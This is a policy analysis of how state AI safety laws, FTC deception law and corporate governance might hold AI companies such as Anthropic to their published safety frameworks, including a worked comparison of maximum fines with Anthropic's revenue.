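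New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and likewise requires companies to carry out the frameworks they publish. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect in January, adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could make breaches much harder to hide if auditors check the company's conduct as well as its documents.

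Companies can't change these laws themselves, but legislators can, and Congress could override all three. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

### How much a $1 million fine matters

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose its framework required it to delay a model that would bring in a tenth of its sales, and the delay lasted six weeks.

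| | Revenue | Profit at an 11% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | $183 million | $20 million |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 8 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Cost of delaying the model for six weeks | $767 million | $84 million |

Releasing the model early would bring in a profit 84 times the maximum fine for one violation. If the company had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fines would equal that profit only after 168 violations. The gap is probably wider, because the company has already paid to train the model and so should earn more than 11% on the extra sales. An attorney general might count each day of a breach as a separate violation, but the fines for 42 violations would still be only half the profit lost by delaying.

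A fine of this size therefore can't deter a company that cares only about money. The act may still work, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could alarm customers, insurers and recruits, and a company's lawyers will usually tell managers to obey the law even if the penalty is small. Legislators could also tie the maximum fine to revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 1% of annual revenue would be about $670 million. A corporation convicted of a criminal antitrust offence can be fined up to $100 million, so American law currently has a much larger maximum penalty for an illegal agreement between companies to hold back than for breaking a safety framework.

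### When a broken promise is deception

A company can also face legal action over promises that no AI law requires it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. State attorneys general have similar powers.

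The FTC has used this law for years to enforce companies' voluntary privacy promises. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their data and then put its customer list up for sale. The shop's majority owner, a Disney subsidiary, eventually paid to have the list destroyed. Consumer law can therefore protect a promise even when the company collapses and a buyer wants what it promised not to share.

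The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy claims and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Deception law can therefore produce a serious penalty, though this one took seven years and a second offence.

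The law is much weaker against an open change of policy. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data that customers had already handed over in reliance on the old promise. By contrast, a Claude subscriber who liked the pause pledge could cancel once Anthropic withdrew it, so the withdrawal was probably not deceptive. A company that kept advertising such a pledge while secretly training past its limit would face much greater legal risk.

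The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had sent them subpoenas. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation could produce the first federal test of whether an AI company's safety claims misled its customers. But the government chooses whom to investigate, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to supply the military without restrictions. A company in that position might reasonably wonder whether the FTC is trying to enforce its safety promises or to punish it for sticking to that refusal.

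| What might hold a company to its promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, by replacing directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | It existed when the pause pledge ended, and nobody knows whether it objected |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control | Its directors, and to some extent two attorneys general | Its directors, subject to the terms agreed with those officials | The earlier nonprofit board lost in 2023 |
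| Staff pressure | Employees who are willing to speak out or leave | The same employees | Succeeded at Google in 2018; reversed a board's decision at OpenAI in 2023 |
| White House accord and Paris Call | Nobody | The signatories | No |
| State AI laws | State attorneys general | Legislators, though companies write their own frameworks | One disputed complaint against OpenAI |
| Deception law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Congress and state legislators | Often for privacy promises; an investigation is under way for AI |

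### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it has a reason not to make one. Anthropic's conduct is a partial test of this. In December 2025, shortly before California's act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic dropped it less than eight weeks after the act took effect.

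Evidence suggests that the act wasn't the main cause, although the timing looks suspicious. Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change before California passed the act, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and Europe also has an innocent reason to keep its legal paperwork separate from a policy it revises several times a year.

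The fines are also too small to explain much. If a promise is worth $5 million to a company in recruits and goodwill, and there is a 10% chance of breaking it and paying $1 million, the expected fine is only $100,000. With a $5 billion penalty like Facebook's, the expected fine would be $500 million, and the company would leave the promise out. The side effect should therefore grow as penalties become large enough to deter companies from breaking promises. The expense of an investigation may discourage some promises even when fines are small.

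Because the documents are separate, California can punish Anthropic for failing to follow its compliance framework, but probably not for failing to follow the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should still cover both. So Anthropic can weaken or miss a voluntary goal, but it would take a legal risk by claiming to have met a goal it missed.

The law has also made companies cover subjects they might have left out. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2026 voluntary policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The framework the law requires must address these dangers whatever the voluntary policy says. Legislators could go further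 and set minimum safeguards for each danger, so that a company couldn't escape a duty by promising less.

Without such minimums, a company that wants outsiders to believe a promise can still put it in the framework that the state enforces. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum spending on its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Both commitments would cost little and be fairly easy to check. Anthropic could do the same with the 14-day wait before using new models for capability research. It could later remove the commitment, but would have to publish the change and its reasons. Until then, California could fine the company for skipping the wait.
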